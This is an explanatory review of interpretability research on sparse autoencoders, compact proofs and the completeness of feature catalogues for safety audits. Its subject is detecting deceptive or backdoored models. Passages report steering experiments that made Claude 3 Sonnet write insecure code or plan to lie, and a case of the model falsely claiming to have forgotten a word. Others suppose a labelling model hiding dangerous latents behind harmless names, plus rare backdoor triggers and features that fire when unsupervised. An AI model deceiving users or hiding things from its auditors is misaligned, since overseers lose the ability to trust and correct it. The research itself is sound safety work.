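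The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from this imaginary network because they can do a vast number of tasks but perform only a few at a time, so sparse latents might suit them better. Sam Marks, another commenter, had tried a partial check with his collaborators. If sparse autoencoders only found patterns in the data, they should also find meaningful latents in a network with random weights. Most of the latents from the random network showed no clear pattern, while those from the trained network looked much better. The autoencoders were evidently finding something the network had learned, though this does not show that the network computes with those latents.

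### Turning explanations into proofs

Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts of a network with random samples, so it measures how well the network performs on average. A proof of the network's performance has to assume the worst about those parts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network could make such proofs shorter.

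They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to give the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks are right 99.92% of the time on average, and all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 9, 17, 18 and 3, it puts about 77% of its attention on 18 and almost all the rest on 17, so the network outputs 18.

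The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It requires no understanding, but every additional number in the input makes it about 64 times longer. Gross and colleagues shortened it in two stages:

- The first proof uses the structure of the network to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. To cover 9, 17, 18, 3, it checks sequences made from 18, 3 and 9 and from 18, 3 and 17, always with 3 at the end. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.
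- Still shorter proofs use the explanation of the attention head. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, a proof can group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful one is present. It no longer has to check every combination of three numbers.

The results, averaged over the 151 networks, show how much certainty each proof gives up:

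| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs need about the same amount of computation, but one guarantees twice the accuracy. The difference comes from how they treat quantities that depend on each other. Suppose a network adds y and −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The sum is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately has to allow for a sum as low as −63. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this looseness by combining the parts that vary together before looking for the worst case.

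They also measured how much of each network a proof leaves unexplained, and found that shorter proofs tended to leave less. Among the shortest proofs, guarantees were stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A bad explanation therefore produces either a long proof or a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

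Even with the 95.3% guarantee, the network could fail on almost 800,000 inputs. To show that a model never does something, a proof would have to reach 100%. It would also need a formal definition of the behaviour, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but not for deliberate deception.

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was noise, the small and seemingly unstructured irregularities that remain after researchers account for the simple pattern in a network's weights. In practice these mostly cancel out. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually around 10, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention head's matrices separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They could avoid this by multiplying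 out the matrices, but that made the proof longer.

This happened in networks with a single layer, and larger models have many more places where errors can build up. Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel. In that case, researchers could understand all the meaningful structure in a model and still be unable to prove much about its behaviour. Gross and colleagues suggested settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would not rule out a rare failure. Later work on mechanistic estimates is related to this idea.

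## October 2023 to late 2024: The first large feature catalogues and what they left out

The disputes of 2023 were about a list of features that nobody had yet made. Anthropic researchers published the first substantial list that October, for a language model with one layer. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each described a list of millions of features for a commercial model, and researchers could start to measure how much such lists leave out.

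Elhage and colleagues had hoped that training models without superposition might make the search for features unnecessary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, concluded that this does not work for language models. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. This happens because a neuron with two meanings can give a lower loss than a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is 0.82 (three quarters of ln 3). If the neuron responds to the first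 two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is 0.69 (ln 2). The remaining option was to search an ordinary model for its features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that receives a layer's activations and tries to output the same activations again. In between, it has to describe them with a few items from a long list. The items are its latents, and it has three parts:

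- The encoder gives every latent a strength. It takes the dot product of the activations with that latent's weights, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, so most strengths come out as zero.
- The dictionary holds one direction for each latent.
- The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results, plus a constant.

In symbols, x is the vector of activations, w and b are a latent's encoder weights and bias, d is its direction, and c is the constant:

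- strength of latent i: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
- reconstruction: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
- loss, if every direction has length 1: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the layer perfectly by copying each neuron to one or two latents of its own, which would explain nothing. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but find out after training what each latent responds to.

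The encoder works much like the simple readout in the three-arrow example, so it can misjudge feature strengths that a search for the smallest set of features would get right. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger search methods but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features the model cannot access, since the model's layers are about as simple as the encoder.

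The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature has strength 1 and λ is 0.2, outputting the true strength gives a penalty of 0.2 and no error. Outputting 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.18 and an error of 0.01, a total of 0.19, so training settles on 0.9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the others to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. At the same sparsity, TopK had a lower error than the penalty method, and Anthropic confirmed a significant benefit in its own comparison. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the text is.

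### A one-layer model and the hope of a complete list

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They recorded 8 billion activations and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, concentrating on one with 4,096. *Towards Monosemanticity* calls the latents "features", as do most papers on the subject, but it takes no position on whether the model is composed of them.

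One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. No neuron is this specific to Arabic script, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a latent there whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. When they fixed latents at high values, the model produced text that matched their interpretations of those latents. The autoencoder is trained without information about how the rest of the model uses a layer's activations, so the match is good evidence that the latents reflect more than patterns in the data. A month earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly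 Interpretable Features in Language Models* had reported independent work with the same method.

These results raised hopes of a complete list because larger dictionaries divided features into more specific ones. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while the dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this feature splitting, and conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would return and a smaller one would cover in about the same range but less detail. If so, a list could be useful long before it was finished, and finding the exact number of features would matter less than people had assumed.

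"Towards Monosemanticity" described how much of the layer its list of features explained as "the question we're least able to answer". Its dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss increase caused by setting the layer's output to zero. The largest dictionary, which had 32 times as many latents and different training settings, recovered 94.5%. The researchers expected each further gain to need more features than the last.

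Even so, Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from July, that he saw very significant progress on superposition, which he would have named as the field's most important open problem a year earlier. He then discussed the obstacles that would come next.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The progress he had in mind included Templeton, Conerly and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

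Many latents were also dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents was 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million usable latents.

The best known of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

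They also found latents for backdoors in computer code, biological weapons, scam emails, flattery, manipulation, and biding one's time while hiding strength. Raising some of these latents changed the model's behaviour. The model wrote code with a well-known security flaw when the latent for insecure code was set to five times its maximum, and it planned to lie to the user when the latent for secrecy was raised. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. Raising a latent for inner conflict made it reveal the word and admit that it could not forget.

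This was encouraging for enumerative safety, because an automatic method had produced a list that included dangerous-looking entries. But Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these entries. Like Elhage and colleagues, they expected a model trained on human writing to represent lies and treacherous allies, and thought that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits that involve the latents. They said they had not shown that any latent was useful for safety.

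When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude simple questions about itself, latents for destructive AI, entrapment and ghosts became active. This came close to the warning sign that Oliver Habryka had hoped to get from innocuous questions, but the researchers could not tell what it meant. The model might use its representation of harmful AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

The dictionaries were too large to read through, since 12 million entries at a minute each would take one person about a hundred working years. The researchers therefore found safety-relevant latents mostly by writing prompts about a topic and looking at which latents responded. A search by topic is unlikely to turn up the "unknown unknowns" that Elhage and colleagues had hoped a list would reveal.

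*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists further limitations. Researchers have no correct answer to check a dictionary against, so they optimise error and sparsity and hope that the result is meaningful. Some features may be spread across several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer would capture them only partly. The dictionaries' training data included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the layer they studied. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

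### GPT-4 and the cost of what is missing

Two weeks later, OpenAI's Gao and colleagues reported on a dictionary of 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their experiments. They reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary, mainly by initializing the encoder's weights as a copy of the dictionary's directions and by separately training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

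The OpenAI researchers also found a more informative way to measure the result. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the usual score was 98.2% of the loss recovered. But that score compares the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. They therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss from scratch, and found it was 10% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

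Ryan Greenblatt's standard for a useful explanation had been 90% with the whole model replaced, whereas Gao and colleagues reached 10% while replacing only a single layer's activations. They had also only reconstructed those activations. A large share of the latents, especially in GPT-4, still responded to more than one thing, though Gao and colleagues thought better methods and larger scale might fix this.

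Larger dictionaries had lower errors, but the improvement levelled off. Gao and colleagues had not expected this, and their formula for the error fitted much better once they added a term for error that no number of latents removes. The published formula implies that a dictionary of 16 million latents, with 128 active per token, should leave about 23% of the variance unexplained. Ten times as many latents would lower this to about 21%, and an infinite number to about 18%. The last two figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and the minimum error falls if more latents may be active at once. But on this evidence, no dictionary of this kind would be complete, however large. Gao and colleagues suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, or have a structure that latents are poorly suited to represent.

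### Who writes the labels

A latent comes without a name. To find out what it stands for, someone has to look at the texts on which it is active, and with millions of latents that someone is usually another language model. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known method in 2023, and Anthropic used a version of it with Claude:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a short explanation of what they have in common.
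2. Given only the explanation, a language model predicts how active the latent will be on other passages.
3. Researchers compare the predictions with the latent's real activity. If the two agree closely, the explanation gets a high score.

By this measure, Claude's explanations of latents scored much higher than its explanations of neurons in both of Anthropic's studies. But an incorrect label can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit, from the work of Bills and colleagues, that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that says the unit responds to every use of "stop" scores well because it covers all the cases where the unit is active, even though it also covers many where the unit is inactive. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

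Checking for it is expensive. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. At that price, simulating 12 million latents would cost at least $1.5 million per text. Gao and colleagues tried a much cheaper method. They described each latent by short patterns of words, then replaced the latents' values in GPT-2 small with values predicted from those patterns. The model still predicted text better than a model that predicts each word only from the one before it. That is a low standard, though the patterns were too simple to describe most concepts.

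A label can also correctly describe the text that activates a latent but wrongly suggest that the latent activates on all such text. The Arabic latent, for example, does not activate on the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent. Templeton and colleagues could check that the bridge was present when the bridge latent fired, but found it hard to measure how often the latent missed the bridge. Anyone using a "deception" latent to detect deception would need to know how often it misses. In a follow-up among the July notes, Anthropic had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to a concept. The results suggested that a broad topic is split among several latents, though it was unclear whether this explained all the misses.

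Automated labels also raise Olah's worry about trusting one AI system to audit another. In one test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the explanations of its own latents, and a person judged whether they matched the concept. There is no sign that it mislabelled anything on purpose, and nobody was using the labels to certify it. In a real audit, people could check a sample. If they found no mistakes in 1,000 random labels, the limit would be 0.3%, the same as for 1,000 test prompts, so up to 36,000 of 12 million labels could still be wrong. That may be good enough for honest errors, which should be scattered at random. But if the labelling model hid ten dangerous latents behind harmless names, the sample would have less than one chance in a thousand of including any of them.

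### London boroughs and concepts seen once in a billion tokens

The most direct evidence on completeness comes from concepts that the model clearly has. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues gave it prompts that mentioned each borough, took the five most active latents, and checked whether any latent's explanation singled out that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

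To see what decides whether a concept gets a latent, they examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. It came down largely to frequency. Elements that people often write about almost always had a latent, and obscure ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were not dead. The rule held for all three dictionaries, and the threshold was similar in all four groups:

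| Dictionary size | Latents not dead | Rarest concept with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million |

Enlarging a dictionary is inefficient because many of the new latents only divide up old concepts. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Other new latents, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

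By the same rule, an even chance of finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires roughly a billion working latents, about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. The training data must also contain enough examples of each concept for the autoencoder to learn it, so Templeton and colleagues expected the amount of data to grow in proportion to the number of features. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues trained on would contain such a concept about 40 times. Training compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so 83 times as much of both would take nearly 7,000 times as much compute for one layer.

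Several latents can together represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This helps with reconstruction but does little for an audit, because an auditor reading the list would see only two harmless entries. To discover what they mean together, the auditor would have to examine combinations of latents, and 12 million latents form 72 trillion possible pairs.

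Missing rare features is a bigger problem for a safety audit than for a list of cities, because some of those features could be dangerous and the autoencoder's loss takes no account of harm. A feature that is active on one token in a billion contributes almost nothing to the average error, whatever it makes the model do. The dictionaries found latents for common dangers such as fraud and biological weapons, which appear in many texts. But a secret phrase that switches a model into a different mode of behaviour might appear in only a few training documents. Features that would become active if a model detected that nobody was supervising it could also be rare, because the model may never have encountered that situation in training.

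A feature that is rare in training can also be active often in use. If a model handled a billion queries a day, each 1,000 tokens long, a feature active on one token in a billion would be active a thousand times a day, and more often if someone learned to trigger it.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed specialised autoencoders for rare concepts. These might find features in a chosen subject with far fewer latents than a general autoencoder would need, but someone has to choose the subject first. An audit that relied on them would again risk missing dangers nobody has thought of.

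### The dark matter of neural networks

Olah drew the general conclusion in another of the July 2024 notes. By his count, the largest dictionary had yielded 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. He reckoned each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Networks might also contain a very large number of features that each store one memorised piece of text.

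He compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but whose effects they can observe, and dictionary learning to a telescope. Early telescopes showed only the brightest stars and better ones show fainter stars, but most of the universe may remain out of sight. He wrote that without a significant breakthrough, features rarer than some level might be "effectively impossible" to find. He left open whether a far more efficient method could change this.

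Olah, the main author of the original plan, had worried about rarely active features in his February 2023 talk, yet his note calls the rarest ones less important because they are uncommon. That is true of a model's average behaviour, but the note does not discuss what rare features mean for a claim that a model never does something. His estimate is also loose, since it assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop rather than a combination of more general ones.

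### Error that does not shrink

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether missing features were the whole problem, in which case researchers could hope to reduce it by building bigger dictionaries. They used "dark matter" to mean the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, which can be measured directly. They studied hundreds of ready-made dictionaries for three open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama family.

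They first tried to predict the error from the activations with a linear function, a fixed table of weights. If a dictionary lacks a direction that the model uses, the error is the part of the activations along that direction, which a linear function can approximately calculate. They could predict about half of the error this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variation in size explained. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

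The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across several orders of magnitude of dictionary size when the number of active latents was the same. In an invented example, a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and half of this is predictable. A much larger dictionary might cut the predictable half from 15% to 5%, but the total would only fall to 20%. Engels and colleagues inferred that the features still to be found are mainly in the predictable part. Their fit also suggests that some predictable error would remain even with very large dictionaries.

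They then trained new autoencoders on the unpredictable part. These reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret than those trained on the predictable part, which suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features of the ordinary kind. Removing it damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it is not harmless noise.

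Engels and colleagues had limited success in reducing the error. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best strengths barely helped, so the encoder's simplicity is not the main cause. Predictions from earlier layers' dictionaries reduced the error more, which fits the idea that some of the structure is spread across layers. Allowing more latents to be active also reduced it, but made the explanation of each token longer.

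### Reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

One possible cause is that some features are not single directions. Engels and others had found circular representations in two language models, and Templeton and colleagues thought such shapes, called feature manifolds, were quite plausible in Claude. Olah gave days of the week as an example. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the week may be one continuous feature instead of seven separate ones.

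A dictionary of single directions can only approximate a circular feature. Suppose that eight latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle and only one can be active at a time. A point halfway between two latents is 22.5 degrees from each, and the reconstruction misses about 15% of its squared length. With sixteen latents, the figure falls to about 4%, but the longer list still describes one feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined how such shapes affect the relation between a dictionary's size and its error. If they are common, researchers cannot infer from a falling error or a growing number of latents that they are getting closer to a complete list.

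Newer models probably make the task harder. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and that their error fell more slowly as researchers added latents. The dictionary used on GPT-4 left it with the loss of a model trained on a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, but any model from 2025 or 2026 that is larger than GPT-4 should need a larger dictionary than that one. By then, researchers were also asking whether latents were the right units to list, and whether they helped with practical safety tasks.

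## September 2024 to 2025: Different dictionaries for the same model

A larger dictionary brings researchers closer to a complete list only if there is one correct list to complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of this kind. From September 2024, several groups tested this idea by comparing different dictionaries for the same model, and most of their results were evidence against it.

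### Splitting and absorption

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, one latent for base64 became three. This kind of splitting does little harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found a typical case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The dictionary has one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case L and another for tokens that start with a capital L. Someone reading the list of latents can easily find both and treat them as a pair.

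Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome kind, which they called absorption. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and looked for the latent that matched it best. In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the best match for S activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". The probe detects the S in "short", and the model can spell the word. But "short" has its own latent, whose direction includes a component of the S direction about a fifth as large as the main S latent's. The "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much.

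Chanin and colleagues then set individual latents to zero while the model named the first letter of "short". Zeroing the "short" latent weakened the correct answer far more than zeroing any other. When they first took the S component out of that latent, the effect disappeared. The model was using the information that "short" starts with S, which the dictionary had stored in the "short" latent instead of a latent for words starting with S.

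The sparsity penalty causes this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", at right angles to each other and both with strength 1. An autoencoder can describe the same activations in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | s | s |
| Direction of latent 2 | w | s + w |
| Strengths on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
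| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | s + w | s + w |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption needs a total strength of 1 on "short" instead of 2, so the penalty is lower. If every direction must have length 1, latent 2 needs a strength of 1.41, still less than 2. Chanin and colleagues proved that for weights of this form, more absorption always means a lower penalty, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs, and only with the general one. They also trained an autoencoder on four invented features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

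They tested hundreds of dictionaries for language models and found absorption in every one. It was more common in larger or sparser dictionaries, and no dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it doesn't count cases where the main latent activates weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. Absorption may also explain some of the misses that Anthropic's researchers had noticed in their own latents.

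### What an inactive latent can prove

Absorption is a serious problem when trying to show that something is absent. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that activates on many examples of deception, labels it "deception", and sees it stay inactive throughout a long test. The model may have deceived nobody, or it may have forged an invoice without activating the latent because a separate latent for forged invoices had absorbed the deception feature. The auditor would not discover this by reading the texts that activate the "deception" latent, because the forged invoice would not be among them.

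Checking circuits does not avoid the problem. Elhage and colleagues had suggested showing that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. An auditor could show that the "deception" latent has no influence on the circuit that produces what the model tells its user, and wrongly conclude that no such feature takes part, when the invoice latent carries the same information into that circuit. This could happen even though both latents are on the list and both labels describe the texts that activate them.

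The S latent gives an idea of how large such gaps can be. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S words it detects with the share of its activations that are correct, is 0.81. If all its activations were correct, it would miss about a third of the S words. Chanin and colleagues could measure this because they had a probe to compare it with, but researchers can't train a probe for a danger they haven't thought of.

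### Larger dictionaries and combined concepts

Leask and colleagues studied how dictionaries change with size, comparing eight for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In a method they called stitching, they added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent represents something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the latent duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represented, and should replace an old latent instead.

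Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the similarity between directions to predict which case applied. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. A small dictionary therefore misses some concepts completely instead of just describing them more coarsely, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding about London boroughs.

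Many of the other latents in larger dictionaries were combinations of old ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A blue square activates two latents in a dictionary with three for colours and three for shapes, but only one in a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although they contain no more information than the six, so a dictionary's size is a poor guide to its completeness. If objects have ten properties with ten possible values each, 100 latents can describe them all, but a dictionary with a latent for every combination would need ten billion.

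To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" was trained to rebuild each direction from a few of its own 2,304 latents, and used about four on average. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E part looks much like absorption. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

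The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so a large dictionary partly restates a small one in more specific terms. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and both language models were small. The breakdown also doesn't show whether GPT-2 computes with "Einstein", with its parts, or with something else. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and concluded that training larger autoencoders was unlikely to find them.

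### Two seeds, two lists

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If there were one correct list of a model's features and autoencoders found it, the seed would not affect the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They presented their work as a test of the hope that listing all of a model's features could show that it will never lie.

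They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This standard is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

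The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%, so two auditors using different seeds would each have roughly 92,000 entries that the other lacked. Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

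Unmatched latents scored lower on average than matched ones in an automatic test of their labels, but a significant fraction scored highly. One high-scoring latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responds to fragments of words. A single dictionary therefore leaves out interpretable latents that another run of the same procedure would include.

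This could mean that the model has one very long list of features and each autoencoder finds a different sample of it. Researchers could then approach the full list by combining many dictionaries. It could also mean that there are many equally good ways to divide up the activations. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, which is surprising if they are all approaching the same list. But larger dictionaries also reach rarer features, and if there are very many of these, two dictionaries would rarely find the same ones. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, but under either one, an auditor cannot treat a single dictionary as complete.

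Dictionaries overlapped more when the autoencoders used an older design with a sparsity penalty than when they used the newer TopK design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that smaller dictionaries of the older type shared more than 90% of their latents. Longer training also increased the overlap, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that it helps only up to a point, and that an autoencoder can work well without its features being reproducible.

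### Good scores for an untrained network

A list also needs correct labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores differ between trained and untrained networks. Using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on each ordinary model and on versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained model's token vectors. As a further control, they replaced the trained model's token vectors with random noise, using a new vector each time a token appeared.

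A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per autoencoder. It then received texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks showed where the latent was active. In many settings, labels for the random networks did about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially in larger models. In the noise control, the labels did little better than chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar for trained and random networks.

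Earlier checks had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Sam Marks and his collaborators had found that most latents from a random network showed no clear pattern. Bricken and colleagues could tell a random one-layer model from a trained one by the scores of its labels, and researchers working with chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smallest models, so the results do not all conflict. They argue that chess is a special case because useful chess concepts need not be rare, while most concepts in language are.

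They suggest, plausibly, that the scores are high because text already consists of many sparse items and a random network largely preserves this structure. A network that has learned nothing can therefore have a latent that responds only to the word "dog", and the label "dog" is correct. Latents in random networks also tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, which supports this explanation. In trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

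Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models. They criticise average scores because these measure how well labels match the latents' activity, not whether the network learned to compute with those latents. As an early attempt at a better test, they measure how many tokens a latent responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also criticises existing tests, and reports redundancy and hidden mixtures of meanings among latents.

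### Features that are not single directions

Both the list and the autoencoder assume that a feature is one direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature needs more than one dimension. Two numbers can often be split into separate features, as latitude and longitude can if they vary independently. Breeds of dog can also be separate features, because a mention usually concerns only one breed. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it in either of these ways.

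A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are not independent and most points need both. If x and y are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1, then x² + y² = 1, so x determines y up to its sign.

Engels and colleagues found such circles using sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents whose directions were similar, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay on a circle in their usual order, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months.

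A circle suits calculations that wrap around, such as finding the day three days after Saturday. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving forward one day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and moving three days is a turn of about 154 degrees, from Saturday to Tuesday. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can answer such questions, and when Engels and colleagues altered the circular representations, the effects on the answers indicated that the models were using them.

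An auditor who read the latents in one of these groups one at a time would see several entries about weekdays and miss the arrangement that makes the calculation possible. A list is still possible under Engels and colleagues' revised theory, which describes activations as sums of many sparse features, each with a few dimensions. An entry might then be a circle instead of a direction, and researchers would have to find the right groups and shapes as well as the right directions.

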